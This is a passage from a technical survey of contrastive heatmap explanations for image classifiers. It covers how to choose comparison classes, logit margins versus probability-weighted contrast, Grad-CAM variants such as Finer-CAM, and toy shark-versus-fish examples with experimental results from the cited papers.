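| Similar classes | 242 | 224 | 192 |
| Object outside the label set | 54 | 49 | 20 |
| Untypical example | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Spurious co-occurrence | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Unexplained failure | – | 62 | – |

When the program explained an error, its explanation matched the panel's 73% of the time, but nearly all of the matches were confusions between similar classes. Of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious co-occurrence, the program identified 7 and left 23 unexplained. Its counts of confusions between similar classes are useful, but its counts of spurious errors are too unreliable to show that a classifier makes few of them.

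Confusions between similar classes explain up to 88% of a model's genuine errors on living things, compared with up to 50% on manufactured objects. Errors also become milder as models improve. For the best models that Peychev and colleagues tested, the program left only about 15% of the genuine errors unexplained. However, the panel judged that 41% of the large transformer's mistakes would be obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes.

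Sharks show how much these counts depend on the superclasses. The program groups the great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead with the grey whale, killer whale, dugong and sea lion. The two rays form a second group, and eleven other fish, from goldfish to sturgeon, form a third. The program therefore counts a shark mistaken for a killer whale as a minor confusion between similar classes, but not a shark mistaken for a sturgeon, although sharks and sturgeons are both fish and killer whales are mammals. The sturgeon error may end up among the unexplained failures. Peychev and colleagues grouped the classes mainly by looks and meaning, which is reasonable for a classifier that works from pictures, but someone studying confusions between sharks and other fish would have to redraw the groups before using the program's totals.

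The category of error helps decide which classes to compare. When the classes are similar, both labels are candidates for the same object, and the contrastive question is most useful. When the object is outside the label set, the official label may be the wrong comparison. For example, the answer to "Why rock beauty, rather than coral reef?" is just that there is a fish in the picture. To learn how the network tells fish apart, we can ask why it chose rock beauty rather than some other fish.

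With spurious co-occurrence, the two labels often describe different things, and the training pictures may explain the error better than a heatmap. When the large transformer wrongly predicted "dishwasher", Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten most similar pictures in its training data, and eight showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. *SpurLens* (2025), which searches for spurious cues in multimodal models, reports that the strongest cue for "great white shark" was fish in three of five models, and the ocean or a boat in the other two. An analyst should therefore check what surrounds the shark before attributing an error to its skin or gills.

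### Which class to compare

In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues list the comparison classes that earlier methods used. Some methods compared the predicted class with all the others together, and some with any other class. Others used the class with the second-highest probability, a class the user picked, or the class a smaller network predicted. The best choice depends on what the analyst knows about the picture and wants to find out.

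For a known error, the obvious comparison is with the true label, which the classifier should have predicted. This works less well when the true class ranks far down the list. If a picture of a great white shark scores highest for sturgeon, then killer whale, then great white shark, removing whatever favoured sturgeon may just change the prediction to killer whale, so the analyst needs to compare great white shark with both.

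A picture from everyday use has no true label, so the predicted class is usually compared with the runner-up, the class the network would have chosen if its first choice hadn't been available. But the runner-up may belong to another object. For one picture of several instruments, ResNet-50 gave cello a probability of 84%, acoustic guitar 8%, banjo 4%, violin 2% and electric guitar 1%. The guitar was a separate instrument on the other side of the picture, so comparing cello with acoustic guitar would mostly show where the cello was. The alternative class for the cello itself was violin, which ranked fourth. A runner-up can also be nearly a synonym of the predicted class, as with "notebook computer" and "laptop", which leaves no visible difference to find.

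To explain a pattern of errors, the analyst can choose the pair of classes from the confusion matrix. In the toy matrix, sharks called fish are by far the largest group of errors, so that is the comparison to study across many pictures. Strong classifiers with many classes seldom have errors so concentrated in one pair. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 481 class confusions in the 378 real mistakes and found that most pairs occurred only once or twice. The most frequent, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, occurred five times each. With so few cases, a cell of the matrix is weak evidence of which classes a network tends to confuse. The analyst can then test on more pictures or pool the classes into groups.

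The network's final-layer weights are another guide, and they require no test pictures. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, measure how similar classes *p* and *q* are by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

$$S_{pq} = \frac{\mathbf{w}^p \cdot \mathbf{w}^q}{\lVert\mathbf{w}^p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^q\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. In the trained classifiers, most pairs had low values, but each class tended to have a few close neighbours.

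The weight-shift argument implies that this measure can change even when the predictions don't. In the toy network, the similarity is 0.05 between fish and shark and 0.10 between fish and dolphin, so dolphin is the closer neighbour. Adding 2 to every class's weight for gill slits changes no prediction, but it raises the two values to 0.72 and 0.48, which makes shark the closer neighbour. Subtracting the average weights of all classes from each class's weights before computing the cosine removes the problem. The weights still don't show how often the shared features occur in real pictures, so a pair with similar weights may hardly ever cause an error.

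A class hierarchy identifies neighbouring classes without using the network. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Vasudevan and colleagues found some agreement between WordNet and confusability. When the true and predicted classes shared a parent, the panel judged 80.9% of the errors to be confusions between similar classes, compared with 54.3% for classes three steps apart. But some classes that look alike in photographs are far apart in WordNet, such as screwdriver and syringe, or goblet and vase, which are four steps apart. Peychev and colleagues consider WordNet fundamentally unsuitable for grouping classes by resemblance. A hierarchy is better suited to questions that come from the subject being studied, such as a marine biologist's question about which sharks a classifier can tell apart.

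### Letting the classifier's doubts form the groups

CWOX, the method of Xie and colleagues, derives the groups from the classifier's own outputs. It runs the classifier on the training pictures and records the top classes for each one, whether or not the first was correct. It then treats each list as a short document whose words are class names, and uses a technique for finding topics in text to group the names that often appear together. If rabbit and hare often appear in the same lists, the classifier has trouble separating them. Because the lists include classes that ranked high but not first, they contain far more information than the errors in a confusion matrix.

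For a new picture, CWOX takes the top classes (at most five in the experiments) and sorts them into these groups. Among the instruments, cello and violin form one group, and the two guitars and the banjo form the other. The method first compares the groups, which shows where each object is, and then compares the classes within each group. When comparing cello with violin, it highlighted the broad bottom of the instrument as evidence for cello and the middle of the strings as evidence for violin.

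Xie and colleagues showed 120 students pairs of heatmaps for two confusable classes and asked which map belonged to which class. Students with machine-learning experience matched 83% correctly with CWOX, 57% with an earlier comparative method and 45% with ordinary single-class maps. The figures for first-year students were 75%, 51% and 40%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the single-class maps did not help either group.

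This is good evidence for comparing classes, but weaker evidence for CWOX's way of choosing which classes to compare. The earlier method also combined its heatmaps by multiplying them, whereas CWOX subtracts them, and the students never saw a version of CWOX without the groups. An automatic test did include that version, and adding the groups improved the score by about 20% for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM. But the test measured how well the maps separated classes within the same group, which favors a method that makes those comparisons.

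The groups need a human check too. Computer mouse and keyboard were grouped because they often share a desk, though nobody would mistake one for the other. For such a pair, the first question is whether both objects are in the picture. If they are, there may be no error to explain.

### How much the choice matters

Zhang and colleagues tested different comparison classes with Finer-CAM, a heatmap method that explains the difference between two logits. They used Birds-525, a collection of photographs of 525 bird species. Their measure, the relative drop, is higher when hiding the brightest 5% of the map lowers the predicted species' score more than its closest rival's.

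| Comparison class | Relative drop |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 0.174 |
| Second most likely species | 0.198 |
| Third | 0.178 |
| Fourth | 0.174 |
| All three combined | 0.192 |

Comparing with the fourth species scored no better than an ordinary heatmap. The table doesn't prove that the second prediction is the best choice in general, because the measure is based on that same class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the second prediction optimises the score directly. A map could show perfectly how the top prediction differs from the fourth species and still score badly.

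For one bird in their pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, which several similar species also have. Comparing the bird with three of those species in turn moved the highlight to the wing, the head and the back. All three maps can be right, since different features separate the bird from different species. A contrastive heatmap therefore can't be interpreted without the name of its comparison class. An analyst who tries several classes should report all of them, not only the one with the most convincing picture.

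Combining several comparisons gives a broader map that did nearly as well here. This map is useful for learning what is distinctive about a species, but for a particular error, it mixes answers to different questions.

### Sharks, fish and the level of the classes

So far, "shark" and "fish" have been classes on the same level, as in the toy network, but real datasets seldom arrange them that way. In CIFAR-100, "shark" is a class inside the superclass "fish". Every shark is therefore also a fish, so it makes no sense to ask why a picture is a fish rather than a shark. The analyst has to take shark out of the superclass and compare it with the remaining classes.

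ImageNet has classes for individual kinds of fish but no general class "fish". Luccioni and Rolnick count 16 fish classes. This matches the program's lists, which contain three sharks, two rays and eleven other fish. To ask "why fish, rather than shark?", the analyst needs one score for the eleven other fish and another for the three sharks, and has to decide how to treat the rays.

Xie and colleagues treat a group as a single compound class. Its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and the corresponding logit for a group *C* is

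$$z_C = \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class *c*. People call this operation log-sum-exp. It gives the logit that one class would need in order to have the same probability as the whole group. Subtracting one group's logit from another's gives the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class's logit raises both group logits by that amount, so the difference keeps its immunity to the weight shift.

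Suppose a picture of a great white shark gets these invented logits:

| Group | Logits of the members | Average | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks | great white 5.0, tiger shark 4.8, hammerhead 2.0 | 3.93 | 5.63 |
| Other fish | sturgeon 5.2, barracouta 3.0, coho 2.5, eight others 0 | 0.97 | 5.40 |

The classifier outputs "sturgeon" because that class has the highest logit, 5.2. The sharks together are 1.25 times as probable as the other fish, but their probability is split between two species. "Why fish, rather than shark?" is therefore the wrong question for this picture. The error is between sturgeon and great white shark, so those are the two classes to compare.

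The average is a poor substitute for log-sum-exp. It puts the sharks almost 3 points ahead, mainly because eight implausible kinds of fish lower the other group's average. Log-sum-exp gives such classes almost no weight. A heatmap of a group's logit does the same, because each member affects the gradient in proportion to its share of the group's probability. Here the great white accounts for 54% of the sharks' gradient, the tiger shark for 44% and the hammerhead for under 3%.

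Group size affects the margin when the classes have similar logits. If all 14 classes had the same logit, the 11 fish would lead the 3 sharks by log(11/3), or 1.3 points, without any visual evidence in their favour. Analysts should keep this difference in mind when comparing groups of unequal size. The groups must also have no classes in common, which is worth checking when using ready-made lists. The superclasses of Peychev and colleagues sometimes overlap. Grasshopper, for example, is in two groups of insects.

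## Computing why one class outscored another

After choosing two classes, the analyst can make the gap between their scores the target output. For classes *a* and *b* and an image *x*, this gap is the logit margin

$$M_{a,b}(x) = y^a(x) - y^b(x)$$

The margin is positive when *a* outscores *b* and negative when *b* outscores *a*. Raising *e* to the power of the margin gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so with a margin of 0.8, *a* is 2.2 times as probable as *b*. The other classes' scores don't affect this ratio because softmax divides every class by the same sum, which cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes for language models. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) defines the margin in the same way and divides it among visual features that people can name.

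Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) had already explained differences between two outputs in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They called such a difference the comparative quantity. In their framework, the analyst picks a quantity to explain, a layer and a set of images, which can be a single image or a whole class. The influence of a unit in that layer is the gradient of the quantity with respect to the unit, averaged over the images.

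One experiment applied this method to a VGG16 network and a picture of a sports car. When the quantity being explained was the output for "sports car", the two most influential units in a middle layer responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When it was the output for "sports car" minus the output for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard top. This makes sense because convertibles also have wheels and sides, but the evidence is only a few example pictures.

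Leino and colleagues subtracted probabilities, not logits. With only two classes the choice hardly matters, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor. With more classes, a feature that raises only a third class's score lowers both probabilities and so changes the difference between them, but it doesn't change the difference between the two logits.

### A shark beside a small fish

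Suppose a picture shows a large shark with a small fish swimming beside it. The task is to name the largest animal, so the correct label is "shark". (Without that rule, "fish" would also be a correct answer.) A new toy network has four channels, again with invented numbers:

| Channel | Pooled value | Fish weight | Shark weight | Share of fish logit | Share of shark logit | Share of margin, fish minus shark |
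|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | +0.3 |
| Water | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Fin | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.3 |
| Scales | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| **Total** | | | | **6.9** | **6.1** | **+0.8** |

The network labels the picture "fish", and scales have by far the largest share of the margin over "shark". The body has the smallest share of the four features because it added almost as much to the shark score as to the fish score. An attribution for the fish logit alone ranks the body first, with 3.3 of the 6.9 points, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the network mistook the shark's body for that of another fish.

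We can check this by setting one channel at a time to zero. Without the body channel, fish still wins, 3.6 to 3.1. Without the scales channel, shark wins, 6.1 to 4.5. Because the last layer is linear, removing a channel changes the margin by exactly that channel's share. Removing a single channel therefore reverses the result only if its share is positive and larger than the whole margin, which is true only of scales.

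Sharks don't have visible scales like these, so the scales probably belong to the small fish. The network averages each feature map over the whole picture, which discards the information about which animal the scales came from. The analyst can edit the picture, for example by painting out the small fish, to test whether they affected the scores. Setting a channel to zero inside the network can't replace this test, because painting out the fish could change the other channels too.

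The fin channel's value could also explain the error. If it had been above about 1.6 instead of 1, shark would have won despite the scales. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether to call the cause too much weight on scales for fish or too little fin detected. Comparing the picture with sharks that the network labels correctly would help. If their fin values are usually around 1, this picture is unusual because of its scales.

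### Reading the signs

The sign of each share depends on the order of subtraction, so a published margin map should state that order. In the table, the shark score is subtracted from the fish score, so positive shares favour fish. Evidence that raises the fish score can still have a negative share. Water, for example, raises the fish score by 1.0 but the shark score by 1.6, so its share is −0.6.

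Visser and colleagues show this by splitting each share into an effect on the target class and an effect on the comparison class. For the body, these are +3.3 and −3.0, so it is mostly shared evidence. For scales, they are +2.4 and 0, so scales affect only the target class. Other features are directly contrastive, raising one score and lowering the other. In the earlier toy network, for example, gill slits lowered the fish score by 0.3 and raised the shark score by 0.8.

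Without this split, a share near zero could mean either that the feature hardly affects either class or that it has large effects on both that nearly cancel, as the body's do here. In the second case, retraining the network could easily upset the balance and make the feature give one class a real advantage.

A heatmap of the margin needs a colour for each class and a neutral shade at zero. Applying ReLU would erase everything that favoured the shark. The coloured areas can still mislead. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's experiments, their maps had much larger negative areas than the originals. They suspected that the two teams had drawn the maps differently, but couldn't confirm it because the original paper didn't describe its procedure.

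### Comparing with several classes at once

Sometimes we want to know why the network chose fish over all the other classes. Suppose the toy network also has the class "whale", with weights of 0.7 for body, 1.0 for water, 0.3 for fin and 0 for scales. The whale logit is 4.4, and the probabilities are 65% for fish, 29% for shark and 5% for whale.

Wang and Wang compare three ways to subtract the other classes. If $\phi^t$ is the attribution for the target class *t* and *c* is the number of classes, then

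$$\phi^t_{\text{mean}} = \phi^t - \frac{1}{c-1}\sum_{s\neq t}\phi^s$$

$$\phi^t_{\text{max}} = \phi^t - \phi^{s^*}$$

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y^s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{y^k}}$$

Mean contrast subtracts the average score of all the other classes. Max contrast subtracts only the score of $s^*$, the highest-scoring of them, so it gives the margin over that class. Weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, subtracts the scores of all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the toy picture, shark gets 85% of the weight and whale 15%.

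| Channel | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | +0.75 | +0.30 | +0.44 |
| Water | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Fin | −0.70 | −1.30 | −1.11 |
| Scales | +2.40 | +2.40 | +2.40 |

All three rank scales first, but mean contrast makes water the strongest evidence against fish, ahead of the fin, because it counts the whale as heavily as the shark even though the whale was never a serious candidate. The problem grows with the number of classes. In a network for 200 bird species, mean contrast subtracts an average in which the closest rival has only 1/199 of the weight, and the positive and negative values of the other species tend to cancel. Wang and Wang found that their mean-contrast maps were almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps, as did Eriksson and colleagues.

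*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) uses an early version of mean contrast. It subtracts the average weights over all classes, including the class itself, from each class's weights. This gives mean contrast multiplied by a constant, which is 2/3 with three classes. The subtraction was meant only to give zero credit to features that help every class equally, and it does that well.

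Max contrast has a different weakness when the target class ranks lower. Whale's strongest rival is fish, and the fin's weight is 0.3 for whale and 0.2 for fish, so the fin gets +0.1. It therefore looks like mild evidence for a whale, although it is much stronger evidence for a shark. Weighted contrast also includes shark and gives the fin −0.3. Wang and Wang show a similar case with a real bird, whose head was evidence for both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. Only weighted contrast showed that the head favoured the cowbird.

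They also criticise max contrast because its maps for the top two classes are exact opposites. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know what distinguishes each class from all the others, but not for someone explaining an error between two known classes. In that case, "why fish rather than shark?" and "why shark rather than fish?" are about the same difference.

Weighted contrast has its own drawback when the true class is known, because it weights that class only by its predicted probability. If the network had assigned nearly all the probability to fish and whale, the shark class would hardly have affected the result, even though the analyst wants to know about the shark.

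### Why explaining a probability gives the weighted contrast

An analyst can compute weighted contrast in one backward pass, without a separate attribution for every class, by using the probability of the target class as the output to be explained. The proof uses only the derivative of softmax. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) works out this derivative step by step.

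A slight rise in the target's own logit $y^t$ raises its probability at the rate $p^t(1-p^t)$. A slight rise in another class's logit $y^s$ lowers it at the rate $p^t p^s$. If *x* is any pixel or internal value that affects the logits, adding up its effects through all of them gives

$$\frac{\partial p^t}{\partial x} = p^t(1-p^t)\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}p^t p^s\frac{\partial y^s}{\partial x}$$

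Taking out the common factor $p^t(1-p^t)$ leaves

$$\frac{\partial p^t}{\partial x} = p^t(1-p^t)\left[\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p^s}{1-p^t}\,\frac{\partial y^s}{\partial x}\right]$$

The fraction $p^s/(1-p^t)$ is class *s*'s share of the total probability of the non-target classes. It equals $\alpha_s$ because the softmax denominator cancels, so the expression in brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients.

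*ECSEL* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to apply. A feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average increase across all classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the toy picture, one more unit of water raises the fish logit by 0.5, but the weighted average increase is 0.61, so more water makes "fish" less probable.

The result carries over to Grad-CAM, because its channel weights are averages of gradients. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that, before ReLU, the map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps:

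$$L^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\,(L^c - L^k)$$

Each term in brackets is the map of one logit margin. An analyst can therefore treat the probability map as a sum of all the pairwise comparisons, with the most likely rival classes weighted most heavily.

Eriksson and colleagues point out that people had computed gradients from probabilities long before Wang and Wang's paper. They think the paper's main contribution was to show that this procedure already compares classes. They missed this on first reading because the paper presents weighted contrast as a new method.

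The logit margin still has an advantage, because its shares add up exactly. In the toy example, the weighted shares add up to 1.06, but the quantity they describe, the log odds of fish against everything else, is only 0.63. The weighted shares correctly show which way a small change would push the result, but they don't divide it into parts. *IG-Lens* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. When standard methods split an output among a network's components, the shares add up to the output for logits but not for probabilities, so the paper adds up gradients along a path to divide a probability exactly.

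### When the network is very confident

The factor $p^t(1-p^t)$ in front of the brackets is 0.23 for the toy picture, but it shrinks as the network becomes more certain. Other versions of the target output have different factors:

| Target output | Factor multiplying the weighted contrast | At p = 0.65 | At p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| Log-probability, $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.35 | 0.001 |
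| Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In exact arithmetic, a small factor only dims the map, and rescaling the map for display restores it. But Cai shows a picture of an axolotl to which a ResNet-18 gave a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the target's own factor becomes zero and rescaling can't restore it. The logit map highlighted the axolotl, but the probability map did not. The same factor shrinks when the probability is close to 0, which is a problem when mapping a true class that the network almost ruled out.

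Small factors distort the results more when an analyst averages over many pictures. If one shark got a fish probability of 65% and another got 99%, the factor in the first shark's probability gradients is 23 times as large. The average would mostly reflect the near-ties and very little of the confident errors, which are often the ones worth investigating.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, tracing a language model's answers back to the training documents it learned them from. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability, so its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p* and nearly vanishes for words that the model predicts confidently. The same algebra applies to image classifiers. In one test, a simple method found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% after the researchers switched to log-odds, and 100%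 when they also kept only each document's ten highest-scoring words.

For heatmaps, Cai proposes adding the logit and the log-probability as the target output. This fixes the axolotl map but is a poor choice for comparing classes. In the toy picture, the combined target gives the body 3.45 and the scales 3.23, so the body ranks first again. As the probability approaches 1, the log-probability's contribution disappears, leaving only the single-class map.

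In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead". The combined map for "hammerhead" highlighted the tail, whereas the maps for correctly classified sharks covered the whole body. Cai suggests that the tail looked like a hammerhead's. That may be so, but the map could highlight the tail even if the tail had raised the tiger shark score just as much. A map of the difference between the hammerhead and tiger shark scores would be a better check.

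High confidence also weakens weighted contrast, and log-odds can't fix this. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the bird experiment on pictures where the second most likely species had a probability below 10%, averaging 1%. They blurred everything except the regions that favoured the top species. Its probability relative to the runner-up was 97.9% with weighted Grad-CAM and 98.1% with the ordinary version, so the comparison added nothing, though it kept a small advantage for regions that counted against the top species. When no other species is at all likely, the weights spread over many species whose maps largely cancel, and weighted contrast starts to behave like mean contrast. For a confident error, the margin against the true class avoids this problem because the analyst chooses which class to compare against.

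None of these targets helps if a feature has already reached its maximum effect earlier in the network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradients are zero, and removing either input changes nothing. If a real network detected scales this way, either of two small fish beside the shark could be enough to produce the full effect. Neither the gradient nor painting out one fish at a time would then show that the scales mattered.

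### Wang and Wang's experiments

When Wang and Wang repeated their blurring test on the albatross picture with the weighted map, the albatross probability rose from 22.1% to 83.5% and the fulmar's fell from 73.1% to 0.2%. Blurring by the ordinary map had lowered the albatross probability to 1.3%. The weighted map had highlighted the regions that separated the two species. Eriksson and colleagues report that this picture is mislabeled in the paper, so the network may not have made an error, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two maps.

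The larger experiment used pictures from five collections of similar-looking classes, limited to those whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, the researchers kept only the regions that favoured it, or only the regions that counted against it, and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's relative probability, which considers only the top two classes. The table gives the average results for the second class with Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network.

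| Collection | Original picture | Favourable regions kept, ordinary map | Favourable regions kept, weighted map | Unfavourable regions kept, ordinary map | Unfavourable regions kept, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 29% | 41% | 78% | 42% | 14% |
| Aircraft | 31% | 62% | 83% | 35% | 15% |
| Food | 29% | 67% | 89% | 32% | 9% |
| Flowers | 29% | 54% | 81% | 37% | 11% |
| Cars | 28% | 55% | 83% | 41% | 10% |

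Keeping only unfavourable regions should lower the second class's probability, but with the ordinary map the probability rose in all five collections. For birds, the favourable and unfavourable regions had practically the same effect, so the ordinary map contained almost no information about which of the two species a region supported. With the weighted map, the probability moved in the right direction every time.

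The top class started with a relative probability of about 70%. Keeping the favourable regions raised this to 75–83% with ordinary maps and 85–91% with weighted maps. The researchers also tried a second attribution method and two other ways of filling in the hidden regions. Weighted maps did better in all 120 comparisons.

Eriksson and colleagues got similar results for the birds. Keeping the regions that favoured the second species raised its relative probability from 29% to 76% with weighted Grad-CAM and to 46% with the ordinary version. They hid the same number of pixels for both methods, so the difference doesn't come from one map having larger coloured areas.

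In another experiment, Wang and Wang slightly changed every pixel in the direction that each kind of gradient indicated, using nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than the alternatives did. Changes in the logit did not match changes in accuracy, because raising one class's score doesn't help if its rivals' scores rise as much. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the pattern. In their results, max contrast also raised probability and accuracy, while ordinary gradients and mean contrast mainly raised the logit. They first had to correct an equation and learn from Wang and Wang that the pixel changes were three times as large as the paper stated.

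The experiments measure success by probabilities, and weighted contrast is the gradient of a probability, so Eriksson and colleagues consider its advantage over logit maps largely a result of the choice of measure. The experiments don't show that weighted contrast is better than a simple margin, because the blurring test left out max contrast. Relative probability depends only on the margin between the top two classes, so a map of that margin might have done just as well.

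### Logit or probability

Wang and Wang conclude that maps of a logit are better at locating objects, while maps of a probability are better at showing what separates the classes. Both findings fit the arithmetic in the toy picture, where the body is the best guide to where the animal is but loses most of its credit when the shark score is subtracted. A comparative map can therefore be good even if it covers only a small part of the animal.

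Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because training adjusts the network according to its probabilities. When the network's answer is correct, the gradient of the target's probability captures a feature's full effect on the training loss, whereas the gradient of its logit leaves out the effects on the other classes. They make an exception for Grad-CAM and similar methods, whose gradients can vanish when the network is confident. They also tried log-probabilities and saw almost no difference in Grad-CAM maps, because on a single picture the maps for the two targets differ only in brightness (see the table of factors). The choice did matter for a method that adds up gradients along a path of altered images, where the factor changes at every step.

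Tests have given conflicting results on whether it is better to explain a class's probability or its logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that methods of the Grad-CAM family do better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path do better with logits. But *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching its own path method from probabilities to logits lowered the score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The better target appears to depend on the method and on how researchers score the maps. Neither test included the margin between two classes.

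Path methods usually start from a blank image, and along the path the network may assign high probability to classes unrelated to the final picture. An explanation of the fish probability therefore compares fish with whichever classes are plausible at each step. Explaining the margin avoids this by comparing fish with shark along the whole path, an advantage that neither test measured.

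## Heatmap methods that compare classes

Grad-CAM can map a logit margin with only a change of target output, but researchers have still proposed other comparative heatmap methods since 2016. Each method compares the chosen class with its own opposite, all the other classes together, a few similar classes, or a set of pictures. Users need to know which comparison a method makes because it determines what the map explains.

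### The early methods

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced contrastive excitation backpropagation. Given a network, a picture and a class, the method starts with a credit of 1 at the class's output and passes it down through the layers. Each unit divides its credit among the units that feed it through positive weights, in proportion to their activation times the weight. To make a comparison, the method constructs an opposite class, such as "non-elephant", by reversing the signs of the final-layer weights for "elephant". It subtracts the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map and keeps the positive part, all in a single backward pass.

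In the toy picture of the shark with the scaly glint, fins contributed 2.0 to the fish score and get 45% of the credit, while water and scales contributed 1.2 each and get 27% each. For "non-fish", all the credit goes to gill slits, the only channel that counted against fish. Fins therefore still rank first after the subtraction, although they don't separate fish from sharks. The method can also use other starting points, such as a credit of 1 on fish and −1 on shark. Scales would then get +27 points and gill slits −20, while fins and water would stay within 5 points of zero. The published experiments used only the opposite class.

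Those experiments tested whether the brightest point of the map fell on an object of the named class. On difficult photographs, where the object was small and other kinds of object were present, the comparison raised the accuracy of GoogleNet, an older convolutional network, from 60.4% to 72.3%. But when a program used the maps to draw a box around the main object, the comparison raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the map usually covered only the object's most distinctive part. The comparison doesn't help plain gradients or class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, because reversing the weights only reverses the signs in their maps.

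Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class's logit among the units of each layer in turn and keeps the total constant. Its maps for a picture's top three classes were almost identical, and even a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked the same. They attributed this to the pattern of active units, which largely determines the pixels that receive credit, whatever the class. Their contrastive version sends the same total back through all the other classes, or through reversed weights, and subtracts the result. With VGG16, it separated a zebra from an elephant in the same photograph, which the ordinary version could not do.

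They also covered a small patch at the brightest point of each map and measured how far the class's output fell. Comparing classes increased the fall from 0.16 to about 0.21 on AlexNet, another older network, but only from 0.37 to about 0.39 on VGG16. A high score on this test is weak evidence of a good explanation, because Guided Backpropagation scored highest on VGG16, with 0.45, even though its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

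Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar. One likely reason is that the subtraction is spread evenly over the rival classes, as in mean contrast, so with 1,000 classes each rival gets only 1/999 of the total. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example where the evenly spread penalty cancels the credit of the input that deserved it and another input gets the credit instead. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) report in *DiffGradCAM* that, for Grad-CAM, subtracting the average of the other logits can reproduce the ordinary maps on normally trained networks. They consider this an advantage because they wanted a replacement for Grad-CAM that is harder to fool by manipulating the network. But if the map doesn't change, the subtraction adds almost nothing to the explanation of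 an error between two similar classes.

Prabhushankar and colleagues, whose spoonbill and flamingo appeared earlier, let the user name the comparison class *Q*. They compute the loss that training would assign if *Q* were the correct label, send its gradient back to the last convolutional layer and average it into channel weights, as in Grad-CAM. This loss is the negative log-probability of *Q*, so its gradient with respect to any internal value *x* is

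$$\frac{\partial(-\log p^Q)}{\partial x} = \sum_{s\neq Q} p^s\left(\frac{\partial y^s}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial y^Q}{\partial x}\right)$$

The map therefore adds up the margins of all the other classes over *Q*, weighted by their probabilities. This is the weighted contrast for *Q* with its sign reversed. With shark as *Q* in the toy picture, fish has a weight of 0.60 and dolphin 0.03, so the map is nearly the fish–shark margin. If another class had a high probability, its differences from shark would also appear in the map.

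Some of the paper's examples are convincing. The map highlighted the roof when comparing a convertible with a coupé, and the snout when comparing a bull mastiff with a boxer. For the mastiff, though, most of the 999 possible comparison classes gave the same map of the dog's face, because the face separates a dog from a golf ball as well as from a minibus. The paper's only evidence is example pictures, without scores. Abhishek and Kamath point out that the method is fast because it needs one backward pass, whereas two earlier contrastive methods had to solve an optimisation problem.

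### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues, a different team from the Zhang and Lin of 2016, argue that Grad-CAM does poorly on similar species because people give it the wrong target output. Their method, Finer-CAM, takes a picture, a target class *c* and a similar class *d*, and needs no picture of *d*. The target output is the logit of *c* minus $\gamma$ times the logit of *d*, so each channel's weight comes from its two Grad-CAM weights:

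$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

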